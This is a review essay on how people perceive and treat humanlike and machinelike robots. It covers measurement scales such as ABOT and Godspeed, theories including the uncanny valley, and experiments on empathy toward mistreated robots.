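# How people respond to humanlike and machinelike robots, and what this implies for design and public policy

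## What makes a robot humanlike, and how responses are measured

Researchers in human–robot interaction study how people perceive, use and treat robots, and much of their work concerns robots' appearance and manner. A humanlike robot has some human features of body, face, voice, movement or manner, from a simple face on a screen to a full human form. A machinelike robot, such as an industrial arm or a wheeled box that delivers food, has none. Many believe that people respond more warmly to humanlike robots, and that they trust machinelike robots less and treat them less kindly. If they are right, this affects what companies should build and what governments should let them build.

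*How Humans Respond to Robots* (2014), which the roboticist Heather Knight wrote for the Brookings Institution, argues that a robot needs no eyes, arms or legs for people to treat it as a social agent, that is, as something with aims of its own. Movement towards a goal can be enough. Knight gives the example of a falling leaf. People see it as an object while it drifts, but if it keeps close to a passing butterfly wherever the butterfly flies, they will say that the leaf has seen the butterfly and is following it.

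Knight's two cases from real robots don't fit the claim equally well. In 2008 Cory Kidd had dieters log their habits with pen and paper, with a touchscreen, or with a touchscreen and a small talking robot. Everyone in the pen-and-paper group gave up within six weeks. Almost everyone with the robot finished and then carried on for two optional weeks, and one woman avoided Kidd's calls because she did not want to give the robot back. But that robot had eyes, which were its only moving parts, so it fits the claim less well than Knight's other case, the PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot with no face. Soldiers sent boxes of PackBot fragments to the manufacturer and turned down a new robot because they wanted the same one back. However, soldiers who feel that a robot has saved their lives have a reason to care about it that a pedestrian passing a delivery robot does not.

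Knight also considered lawmakers, writing that good design choices "may reduce policy pressures over time". She illustrated this with a story she called a legend, in which early seat-belt warnings spoke to the driver, owners came to resent taking orders from a car, and manufacturers replaced the voice with a beep. She concluded that some robots should be deliberately machinelike. She did not think design would solve every problem, and she wanted protections for people who might come to rely on a robot in place of human company. Her idea that good design may spare lawmakers a conflict is more a hope than a finding.

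### Four robots on one scale

*Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, by Bertram Malle, reports scores for robots on a scale from 0 (not at all humanlike) to 100. The UR3, a small factory arm, scores 6.1, and GoCart, a wheeled delivery cart, scores 11.1. Nao, a doll-sized plastic humanoid, scores 45.9. A humanoid has a head, torso and arms but is still plainly a machine. Geminoid, an android that the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro modelled on himself, scores 92.6. An android has artificial skin and hair, and its maker wants it to look as much like a real person as possible.

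Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and three other researchers presented the scale, called the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), in 2018. According to Paul Marks in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the team collected photographs of 200 robots and had 98 online workers rate how humanlike each one looked. More than 1,000 others then marked which of 18 physical features each robot had, such as eyebrows, fingers, hair and wheels. From both sets of answers, the team derived a formula to predict the score of a new design. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises the score to 30.1.

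The database now holds 251 robots, and other researchers use it as a source of stimuli. A team at TU Berlin, for instance, had 300 people judge every robot in it on its capacity to plan and act and its capacity to sense and feel. People generally judged the robots more capable of planning and acting than of sensing and feeling.

ABOT scores do not account for how a robot behaves. Jibo, a tabletop assistant that talks and dances, scores 1.4, well below the factory arm. Its designers gave it a sociable manner, so it counts as humanlike in the broad sense used here, but ABOT's raters saw a still photograph and answered the question "How physically human-like does this entity look to you?" Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist then at the University of Plymouth, complained to Marks that such pictures lose both movement and size. Rodolphe Gelin of SoftBank Robotics, which made Nao, objected that features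 such as hair and eyebrows belong to androids, and said his company thought gesture and speech did more to make a robot humanoid. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the gap he described is real, and an ABOT score is therefore safest as a measure of looks alone.

To fill part of the gap, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, added 49 mostly recent robots to the collection and changed what people rate. Their ten-item scale measures whether a robot looks able to take in information and respond to the person in front of it, though people still judge from pictures.

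### What the maker builds and what the observer sees

People can see human qualities in a robot that has hardly any human features, as the PackBot's owners did. This is called anthropomorphism, but researchers have used the word loosely. One review of 57 studies found seven definitions, and the most common practice was to give none. Starting from that review, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish two terms by who is responsible. They use "anthropomorphism" for what happens in the person who perceives the robot. When a developer gives the robot a nose, a voice or human manners, they call it "anthropomimesis", from the Greek for imitation. A plainer name for this is "humanlike design".

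The division matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose an owner grows so attached to a robot that she neglects her friends. If the robot is a plain disc-shaped vacuum, the attachment comes mostly from her, and the sensible remedy might be to tell her more about the machine. If the maker gave it a pleading face and a voice that says it gets lonely, Axelsson and Shevlin would hold the maker responsible, and a regulator would look at the design. They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, who may see a person in a very plain machine. A developer who sells to them may be responsible even if the design is restrained.

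A robot's design seems to influence how people perceive it without fully determining it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's HSR, a wheeled machine with a gripper (ABOT score 9.9); Nao; or Nadine, a very lifelike android (97.0). Participants read that the robot had done various chores and wrote the explanation they would expect from it. Explanations that referred to a mind were more common for robots that looked more humanlike, but they were the majority for all three robots. One participant wrote that the HSR "wants to look after the user's health".

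The coders used generous criteria. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to the robot's powers of perception, though many people would describe a thermostat-like device in the same way. The size of the majority is therefore probably somewhat overstated. The comparison between robots is more reliable because the coders used the same rules for all three. It suggests that design affects how people perceive a robot but is not the only influence.

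Researchers disagree about how readily people anthropomorphize robots. Knight called anthropomorphism our default response to robots that move. Malle describes it as an inference from particular cues, such as eyes or actions that respond to one's own, and denies that it is automatic. The two views may be closer than they sound, since a moving robot that reacts to people provides one of Malle's cues.

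### The Godspeed questionnaire

Axelsson and Shevlin point out that ABOT combines the two sides of their division, because it uses features that a designer controls, such as eyelashes, to predict what an observer will perceive. The field's other common instrument, the Godspeed questionnaire, asks observers directly. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) wrote it for engineers, who tended to improvise their own questionnaires. In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, they argued that a questionnaire, like a voltmeter, needs proof that it works. Godspeed respondents mark a point from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposite words.

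The Godspeed questionnaire has become widely used. *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) reports translations into 19 languages. *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Weiss and Bartneck, 2015) found 69 studies that had used at least part of it. The last column below gives the 2015 paper's count for each scale.

| Scale | Sample word pairs | Studies (of 69) |
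|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | machinelike/humanlike, moving rigidly/moving elegantly | 38 |
| Animacy | dead/alive, mechanical/organic | 38 |
| Likeability | unfriendly/friendly, awful/nice | 46 |
| Perceived intelligence | incompetent/competent, foolish/sensible | 46 |
| Perceived safety | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm | 37 |

The Godspeed questionnaire is popular, but the HRI Scale Database's entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives it only 23% against a checklist for sound scale-building, mainly because its developers did not test statistically whether the items group together under its five headings. Ho and MacDorman made a more damaging criticism. They suspected that the Godspeed scales partly measure how warm a character seems, whatever the heading. If so, a study that finds people like "humanlike" robots more may partly show that people like robots they find warm. Weiss and Bartneck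 reply that the critics used video clips, some of animated characters, when the questionnaire was meant for actual robots. That is a fair point about the test, but it does not show that the suspicion is wrong.

The problem also affects summaries of the field. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* statistically pools 49 studies with 3,556 participants and relies on Godspeed scores. It tests the hypothesis that liking rises with human likeness, drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect, and then recovers.

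Bartneck and colleagues warned against reading the scores as absolute values. A 3.8 for one robot means little without a score for another robot, or another version of the same one, from similar people in the same setting. Such comparisons are hard to make across laboratories. The 69 studies used 35 different robots, and 62 of the studies used only one robot each.

### Six responses that can come apart

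The Godspeed questionnaire includes questions about both what the robot seems like and how the respondent feels. Researchers also study other responses, and a robot can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Liking is the simplest response to measure, and means whether people find the robot pleasant, friendly or nice. Perceived safety is how dangerous the robot seems and how comfortable people feel near it, which may have little to do with the real risk of injury. Bartneck and colleagues checked their version of the scale by showing 16 people an industrial arm moving at three speeds. People reported feeling more anxious the faster it moved. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* that danger needs its own measure, because people seldom think about safety until they feel unsafe. Their 12 questions include how menacing the robot was and how likely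 it was to cause pain, and the answers predicted their data better than Godspeed's safety items did. The HRI Scale Database rates this newer scale 100%, though the database and some of the scale's developers are at the same university.

Trust is a willingness to rely on the robot, but questionnaires are based on different ideas of what that involves. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration (2026)* used two of them. One includes the question "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", which calls for a judgement of performance. The other includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A robot that performs well but moves jerkily could score high for trust on the first and low on the second.

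Acceptance means willingness to use a robot or have it around, and it depends on the robot's job. Knight describes an experiment in which people chose a face for an assistive robot. For help with bathing, most people strongly preferred something that acted purely as equipment, but the robotic face was the least popular choice for advice on investing money.

Empathy is concern for the robot as though things could go badly for it. Researchers often look for it in what people say unprompted. In *It was Tragic (2025)*, participants switched off a robotic arm, a very machinelike robot, and researchers counted how many spontaneously described its final movement as if the arm were alive. The researchers also used the Godspeed questionnaire and interviews.

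Researchers also measure behaviour, such as whether people help the robot, obey it, avoid it or damage it. In one study that Knight recounts, participants did team exercises with six robotic dinosaurs, and then the experimenters handed them a hammer and told them to destroy the robots. All the participants refused at first. Bartneck and colleagues considered observed behaviour more reliable than questionnaires, which people fill in afterwards and may answer in whatever way seems socially acceptable. But scoring video is slow, and some feelings never show in behaviour. Researchers can measure heart rate and skin conductivity in real time, but anger and joy can produce the same readings.

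### How large is a difference, and how sure is it?

Whatever the response, a study usually ends with a comparison of averages. Take an invented example. Fifty people rate a delivery robot with a face for likeability, and fifty others rate the same robot without one. The averages are 3.6 and 3.2 on the five-point scale. Whether 0.4 of a point is a lot depends on how much individuals differ anyway, so researchers divide the difference by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If that spread is 0.8 in both groups, the effect size, written d, is

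d = (3.6 − 3.2) / 0.8 = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.5, the two groups' opinions overlap a great deal. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the face will have a higher opinion of the robot than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64 times in 100. Because d has no units, researchers can also use it to compare studies that used different questionnaires.

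Another hundred people would give a somewhat different figure, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. For the invented study, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the face probably helps, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. With 20 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.1. Because that range includes zero, the study could not rule out that the face made no difference or even did slight harm. Small samples are common in this field. Half of the 18 Nao studies that Weiss and Bartneck examined closely had fewer than 30 participants.

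## Theories of why machinelike robots might be treated less warmly

If a face makes people like a delivery robot more, the reason matters for designing the next one. If people respond to the eyes themselves, the maker can paint a pair on the robot. If they respond to purposeful movement, the robot already has that. But if eyes lead people to expect conversation, adding them could backfire when the robot can't talk.

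### Shapes that chase and hide

In the oldest experiment that bears on the question, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. The one exception wrote about a "large solid triangle", but by the end she was calling it "he".

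Heider and Simmel attributed this to how the shapes moved. The triangles and the disc started and stopped by themselves, while the door moved only when one of them was touching it. Viewers therefore took the shapes to be the source of the movement, and everyone saw the shapes pushing the door rather than the door pushing them. Once viewers see a shape as moving itself, they look for its motive in the surrounding events. The disc's entry into the rectangle was ambiguous by itself, but the triangles were fighting outside at the time, so most viewers thought the disc was hiding.

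The way a machinelike robot moves could affect whether it seems alive or looks like equipment. A delivery robot sets off by itself, waits at the kerb and steers round a dog. A factory arm that repeats one motion all day gives people far less to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how strongly people respond socially to motion alone. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, class it as a weak cue. They mistakenly describe Heider and Simmel's 1944 film as dots moving at random, when every scene was planned, including the fight and the chase. But the film supports their broader point that movement matters most when people can see a purpose in it. They also cite an experiment in which a wheeled robot called Ava seemed more of a social presence when it gave way to people in a hallway.

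### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people applied social rules to desktop computers. Nass reports, for example, that people were polite to a computer that asked them to evaluate it. People also thought a computer knew more about love and relationships if it had a female voice, and more about technical subjects if it had a male voice. The researchers called this idea "computers are social actors", and Nass and Byron Reeves later extended it to television and other media.

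Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, proposed that a cue such as language triggers a well-practised social habit, which the person follows without stopping to think that it doesn't apply to machines. They denied that anthropomorphism could explain the results. On their account, a person can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

Taken literally, this theory gives little reason to expect people to be cold towards machinelike robots. People were polite to the computers in the politeness research even though those computers had essentially no bodies. Lombard and Xu's revision does predict a difference, because it ranks the cues. They hold that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or the shape of a person or animal can each produce a social response on its own. Size, wording, motion and a machine-sounding voice are less reliable. A delivery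 box that rolls and beeps has only weak cues, so a human voice should make a large difference to how people respond to it.

However, that might be a poor way to improve the box. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes a study in which people trusted a computer agent less, and disclosed less private information to it, when its face was machinelike and its voice human, or the other way round, than when the two matched.

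Other evidence suggests that people do not treat machines quite as they treat each other. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants typed messages to a computer that gave scripted replies. Some believed they were writing to a program and others to a person in the next room. Those who thought they were writing to a person did much more to build a relationship. A purely mindless habit should not depend so heavily on what people believe about the other party.

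### Human knowledge, prediction and company

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out a theory of anthropomorphism. The theory holds that people guess what is going on inside an unfamiliar thing by reasoning from what they know about being human, because they know more about that than about being anything else. Three conditions make them more likely to do so.

Three things make people more likely to anthropomorphize a robot. The first is a cue that brings knowledge about humans to mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a humanlike body, voice and gestures as triggers, along with signs that the robot belongs to the person's own group. The second is a need to understand and predict the robot. This need grows with uncertainty, and Harris (2020) notes that people are more likely to anthropomorphize machines that do not work as intended. The third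 is a need for company. People who lack human connection look for it elsewhere and, as *Anthropomorphism of Robots* explains, may invent it.

A designer only partly controls how much a robot seems like a person. If the theory is right, a boxy delivery robot that keeps getting stuck outside a lonely man's house might seem more like a person to him than a humanoid in a busy showroom would. A reliable factory arm would be among the robots least likely to seem like a person to the team working around it, since they have each other for company and know exactly what it will do next.

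But people can see human qualities in a machine without being kind to it. A driver who swears at a car that won't start is anthropomorphizing it, but not treating it warmly. The theory still has to explain why perceiving a mind in a machine would lead people to treat it well.

It also conflicts with Nass and Moon's account. Lombard and Xu think both processes occur, one quick and unreflective, the other more considered. Researchers could tell them apart by asking people who have just been polite to a robot whether they think it has a mind. If those who firmly say no were just as polite as the rest, habit would be the better explanation.

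### Acting and feeling

The kind of mind people see in a robot may help explain how warmly they treat it. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. A respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. The 18 mental capacities in the surveys fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience was about feeling and included hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency was about acting and included planning, memory and self-control.

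The abilities to feel and to act were related to different moral judgments. The more a character seemed able to feel, the more painful people thought they would find it to harm that character. The correlation was 0.85, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, compared with 0.26 for the ability to act. Judgments that a character deserved punishment were more strongly correlated with its perceived ability to act (0.82) than with its perceived ability to feel (0.22). How much people liked a character was related to both abilities.

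Theriault and Young (2014) contrast robots, which seem better at acting than at feeling, with babies, which seem the opposite. Applied to robot design, the theory predicts that a face or a cry would give people the impression that a robot can feel, which would make them reluctant to hurt it. People would see a factory arm as able to act and would have little sympathy for it. However, the correlations are based on only 13 characters, and only one of them, Kismet, was a robot, so they are a weak basis for comparing robots.

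Seeing a robot as able to feel may also make people uneasy. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, showed people a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Half the participants saw it from the front and half from behind, where only wiring and components were visible. Those who saw the face thought Kaspar more able to feel, but no more able to act, and they were more uneasy. Their unease averaged 1.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.32 for the other group (d of about 0.65), although both averages were near the "not at all" end.

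In a second experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer without seeing a body or face. Unease averaged 1.22 when the computer was merely powerful, 1.36 when it could plan and control itself, and 3.27 when it could feel hunger and fear. Gray and Wegner concluded that people are happy for machines to do things but not to feel things. If this conclusion and the 2007 survey are both right, the same face could make people unwilling either to hit a robot or to have it in the house.

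### Warmth and competence

Another theory draws on how people judge strangers by what psychologists call warmth (whether the stranger means well) and competence (whether the stranger can act on those intentions). Warmth seems to matter more. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) cites research by Susan Fiske and colleagues in which warmth accounted for 53% of the variation in how people perceived social behaviour.

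A factory arm shows plenty of competence but no sign of good or bad will, so people might respect it but feel little for it. A smile or a friendly tone would signal good will, even without a humanlike body. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people liked Pepper, a humanoid robot, better when it used warm language, and the warmth made up for some of its mistakes. But Pepper has a face, so it is unclear whether friendly wording would help a robot without one as much.

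Researchers can't easily test this theory with the Godspeed questionnaire, because its anthropomorphism scale may itself partly measure warmth.

### Expectations that a body raises

All these theories give humanlike robots some advantage, but Knight describes a disadvantage. People know how humans behave, so the more a robot looks like one, the better it has to act. Someone who sees a robot with a mouth expects it to speak and then to understand, and is let down when it doesn't understand a simple question. Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur, avoids this problem because nobody knows how a baby dinosaur should behave.

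Lower expectations may favour machinelike robots over time. People don't expect a box-shaped delivery robot to chat, so they are unlikely to be disappointed when it can't. They might respond more warmly to a humanoid at first but no longer do so after a month of failures. A study that measured only first impressions would miss this change.

### Mori's uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori was a robotics professor in Tokyo when he wrote *The Uncanny Valley* in 1970 (authorised English translation, Mori 2012). He plotted people's affinity for a thing against its likeness to a human being, on a single curve that shows both the attraction and the risk of human likeness.

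On Mori's graph of affinity against human likeness, the industrial robot is near the origin because people "hardly feel any affinity" for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. Past the top, affinity falls below zero. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold and limp. The curve then rises to its highest point, a healthy person. Mori thought movement exaggerates the whole pattern. People feel more affinity for an industrial robot if its gripper moves like a human hand, and they find the prosthetic hand more disturbing when its fingers move. He recalled a robot at the 1970 Osaka exposition with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile became creepy when slowed to half speed.

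Mori based the uncanny valley on experience and intuition, not data. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* notes that later studies have rarely confirmed his claim that movement amplifies the effect, and it found too few very humanlike robots in past research to test the predicted drop in affinity.

On Mori's curve, people are indifferent to factory arms and dislike androids. His hypothesis therefore only partly supports the belief that people treat machinelike robots less warmly. He advised designers to aim for the curve's first peak, before affinity drops, and predicted that a deliberately nonhuman design could create a safe level of affinity. His example was glasses, which don't look like eyes but can be charming.

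Mori suspected that the eerie feeling comes from an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. Later researchers have proposed many other causes:

- People take in a face as a whole and notice small errors in its proportions, especially when it looks real.
- Features clash, as when human skin surrounds oversized eyes.
- The viewer can't decide whether the thing is a person or a machine.
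- It shows signs of disease, or of being a poor mate.
- It seems to feel, although the viewer knows that it can't.

In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine classes of theory. Their 136 participants rated pictures that included normal and distorted faces, cats and houses. Theories about seeing a face as a whole correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects, threat avoidance predicted seven, and uncertainty about categories predicted only three. They acknowledged that the tally depends partly on which hypotheses they chose. The hypotheses also concerned still pictures, not robots, so the ranking may not hold for an android that walks and talks.

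According to MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, seeing a humanlike robot for a twentieth of a second can be about as eerie as seeing it for three seconds, though the shorter look leaves very little time to reflect on whether the robot has feelings. Yet Gray and Wegner's supercomputer also unsettled people, and it had no face. The feeling probably has at least two causes, one being how the machine looks and the other what people believe about it.

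### Where the predictions conflict

Mori himself placed the industrial robot on his curve. Most of the other entries below are inferences from theories developed without these four robots in mind.

| Theory | Factory arm | Delivery box | Humanoid | Android | Conflict, and what would separate the theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled motion | Seems alive only if its movements look purposeful | Seems alive | Seems alive when moving | Seems alive when moving | Conflicts with theories based on looks. Compare the same box moving with a purpose, moving at random and standing still. |
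| Computers as social actors | Few social responses | Some, and more with a human voice | Strong | Strong | Conflicts with the three-factor theory over whether people must see a mind. Check whether people who deny the robot a mind are still polite. |
| Three-factor theory | Little anthropomorphism | More if it is unpredictable or the observer is lonely | Much | Most | Conflicts with theories based on design alone. Show one robot to lonely and sociable people, working and faulty. |
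| Acting and feeling | Little sympathy | Little sympathy | More sympathy, some unease | Most sympathy, most unease | Predicts protection and avoidance together. Describe a plain machine as able to feel, then measure both. |
| Warmth and competence | Able but cold | Able, and warm if its manner is friendly | Warm if its manner is friendly | Depends on its manner | Conflicts with theories that require a humanlike body. Vary the manner and keep the body the same. |
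| Raised expectations | Seldom disappoints | Seldom disappoints | Liked at first, less after failures | Largest fall | Reverses the usual ranking over time. Measure liking on the first day and again after weeks of use. |
| Uncanny valley | Indifference | Indifference | Affinity | Eeriness | Conflicts with any steady rise in liking. Test many robots across the whole range, including several androids. |

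## Experiments on empathy, harm and help

Researchers have tested these theories' predictions about sympathy by showing people someone mistreating a robot, and by asking people to mistreat one themselves.

### Four mistreated robots

For *Empathizing with robots* (2009), Laurel Riek and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 120 participants saw people mistreat four robots, ranging from mechanical to humanlike. Participants empathized more with the more humanlike ones. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) reports that in related 2009 work, Riek's team asked viewers how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake, and that viewers preferred the humanoids.

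The earthquake question may not be a good test of sympathy, because people might favour a humanoid for looking expensive. The four robots probably also differed in size, colour and charm as well as in human likeness, so one appealing robot could account for much of the result. People who were generally more empathetic did not feel more for the robots, which casts some doubt on whether the experiment measured empathy.

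### Teammates and opponents

Riek's participants had no connection with the robots, but Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, made people and robots teammates. She divided 81 students at New Mexico State University into teams of two people and two robots, and the teams competed at guessing prices. For 45 students, the robots were Naos, which sat on a table and introduced themselves in English. For the other 36, they were iRobot Creates, discs with the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which sat on the floor and beeped.

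After each round, one player on the winning side assigned each of the eight players a blast of noise at a different level, from 80 decibels, about as loud as piano practice, to 135, which is above the threshold of pain. Fraune told the students that the robots heard much as people do and found the noise just as unpleasant. She had rigged the game, and nobody heard anything louder than 100 decibels.

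The students gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents, and to people than to robots. Team mattered more, accounting for 59% of the variation in volume after the analysis set aside the other factors, compared with 18% for whether the player was a person or a robot. Students even gave softer blasts to robot teammates than to human opponents.

The kind of robot made little difference. Students did not give Naos reliably softer blasts than Creates overall. They did treat Naos and people more alike than Creates and people, but that effect accounted for only about 5% of the variation. How well students treated a robot evidently did not always match how much they liked it. They felt less positive about the Creates on their own team than about their human opponents, yet still tended to give their robot teammates the softer blasts.

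Fraune varied the robots' looks and speech together to avoid a mismatch, so her experiment can't separate their effects. It was also too small to detect a slight advantage for humanlike robots. Students could give each blast level to only one player, so they were ranking the players. A student could rank a robot teammate ahead of a human opponent out of team spirit, without much concern for how the robot felt.

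### A job or a life story

What people know about a robot can also change how they treat it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, asked 151 people in London cafés and libraries to read about robots with the same abilities but different jobs. Some read about robots that did commercial work, such as selling in a shop, and others about robots that gave social support, such as keeping lonely people company. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the social robots' capacity to feel emotions at 25.9 and the commercial robots' at 13.5. They rated both kinds at about 68 for the capacity to think.

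In a later experiment, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit a laboratory with four robots in it, and that they could shield only three. A sentence or two described each robot as having high or low social value, or high or low economic value. People then rated how willing they were to sacrifice each one, on a scale up to 7.

The robot with high social value scored lowest, at 2.95, followed by the one with high economic value at 3.60. Both low-value robots scored about 5.5. So people mainly protected whatever was valuable, as they might with any equipment. The social robot's advantage over the equally valuable commercial one was smaller, with a d of about 0.3, but it came from wording alone. If it carries over to real machines, a firm could win some sympathy for a plain, box-shaped delivery robot by telling people that it keeps housebound customers company.

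Kate Darling and two colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested how a story about a real robot affects the way people treat it. They had 101 people watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scurries like an insect, either moving or lying still, then handed each person a mallet and told them to strike it. A third of the participants got no story. Another third read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. The rest read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since.

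Darling and colleagues found that people hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds with no story, 5.44 for Frank and 6.06 for the unnamed object. These differences are less secure than they look, because the researchers used a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual test, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 9 times in 100, above the customary limit of 5. The effect was clearer when the toy lay still. People then hesitated for 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without one.

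Movement by itself made no reliable difference, which is surprising given Heider and Simmel's findings with moving triangles. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the toy's insect-like scurrying, or that the movement was too simple to match what the story had led them to expect.

People who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 for the rest. Riek and colleagues had found no such link. In an interview with Lalji, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), Darling said that giving the toy a name and a backstory "had a huge effect on the high-empathy people". Her data don't show that the name in particular had this effect, though, since people hesitated at least as long over the nameless object as over Frank.

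Hesitation is also hard to interpret. For *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), Riddoch and Cross told people to hit a humanoid robot, stopped them once they had stood up to do it, and asked what they had been thinking. Some had thought of the robot as a social being. Others had worried about what it cost, found the mallet unconvincing, or still been taking in the instruction. In Darling's experiment, people who had just read about Frank's favourite colour might well have needed two more seconds to take in the instruction to hit him. But that would not explain why compassionate people hesitated longer, so some of the delay was probably due to sympathy.

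Knight describes a workshop, run by Darling, where people at first refused to smash robotic dinosaurs. It was a demonstration and had no comparison groups with a plain machine or a dinosaur they had not played with, so we cannot tell whether the reluctance came from the dinosaurs' looks, the time people had spent with them, the price of the toys or the presence of an audience.

### Three films of robot abuse

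In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also studied robots' appearance. They recruited 201 people online and showed each one of three internet clips, about 35 seconds long, in which people abused a robot. Software analysed the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams, and afterwards the viewers rated their feelings and wrote their thoughts.

| | Six-legged "spider" | Basic two-legged robot | Humanoid |
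|---|---|---|---|
| What people do to it | Break off its legs one by one | Kick and push it so that it falls | Hit, shove and taunt it |
| Perceived human likeness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger that viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt that viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues found that both upright robots, the basic two-legged one and the humanoid, made people angrier than the spider did, with a d of about 0.6. This finding is more reliable than the one they emphasize, that the basic two-legged robot drew the most anger on viewers' faces. Viewers reported almost exactly as much anger over the humanoid. The facial measure counted expressions that lasted less than a second, and even the film of the two-legged robot produced fewer than one for every two viewers, so a few expressive people could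 have made much of the difference.

The paper also reports an uncanny valley, because the two-legged robot gave viewers more of a spine-tingling feeling than the other two did. Three robots, none of them close to passing for a person, are weak evidence for that conclusion. Viewers rated the two upright robots about equally humanlike, and the difference in eeriness between them could have been due to chance. The paper also describes the humanoid inconsistently, as having a human form and an expressive face in the methods section but as four-legged and animal-like in the account of viewers' comments.

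The abuse was different in each film, so it is hard to attribute the difference in anger to the robots' looks. Severity can't explain the difference, because the spider was damaged the most and drew the least anger. The people's apparent motives might explain it. Several viewers of the spider film thought they were watching a test of how the machine coped with shorter legs. In the other two films people laughed as they kicked and pushed, and one viewer of the two-legged robot "imagined a small child being bullied". To separate motive from looks, researchers would have to film the same person laughing and kicking all three robots.

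*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026), by much the same team, identifies the humanoid as a Unitree G1, which walks on two legs. The number of participants, their ages and the ratings of human likeness all match the earlier paper, so this is almost certainly a second analysis of the same 201 people. The evidence for their anger at the abuse of the upright robots therefore still comes from only one experiment.

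This experiment added a measure of moral outlook. The team scored how much weight each person gave to care and fairness, subtracted the weight they gave to loyalty, authority and purity, and called the result "progressivism". They split the participants into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. People in both halves responded more strongly to the upright robots, and the effect of the robot did not depend reliably on outlook. People in the high-scoring half were more willing to be physically near the robot, whichever robot it was (5.97 against 5.46).

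Yang and colleagues conclude that human likeness determines whether people care about a robot, and that moral outlook determines how they reason about it. Their evidence on reasoning comes from written answers, which they sorted into themes. People in the low half who saw an upright robot tended to judge the character of the people kicking it, and about 40% of them favoured some form of protection for robots. People in the high half also condemned the kickers' character, so the two halves differed in emphasis, but they were more likely to look ahead, for instance to laws that might be needed if robots became sentient. Most people in both halves thought property law was enough for the spider.

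### Abuse as a cue

Films of abuse are also difficult to interpret because abuse can itself make a robot seem to have a mind. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) cites experiments in which people attributed more mind to a robot, or even a corpse, after someone had deliberately harmed it. One explanation is that people who see a cruel act expect it to have a victim. If a study shows only abused robots, researchers can't tell how much of the sympathy is due to the robot itself and how much to the abuse.

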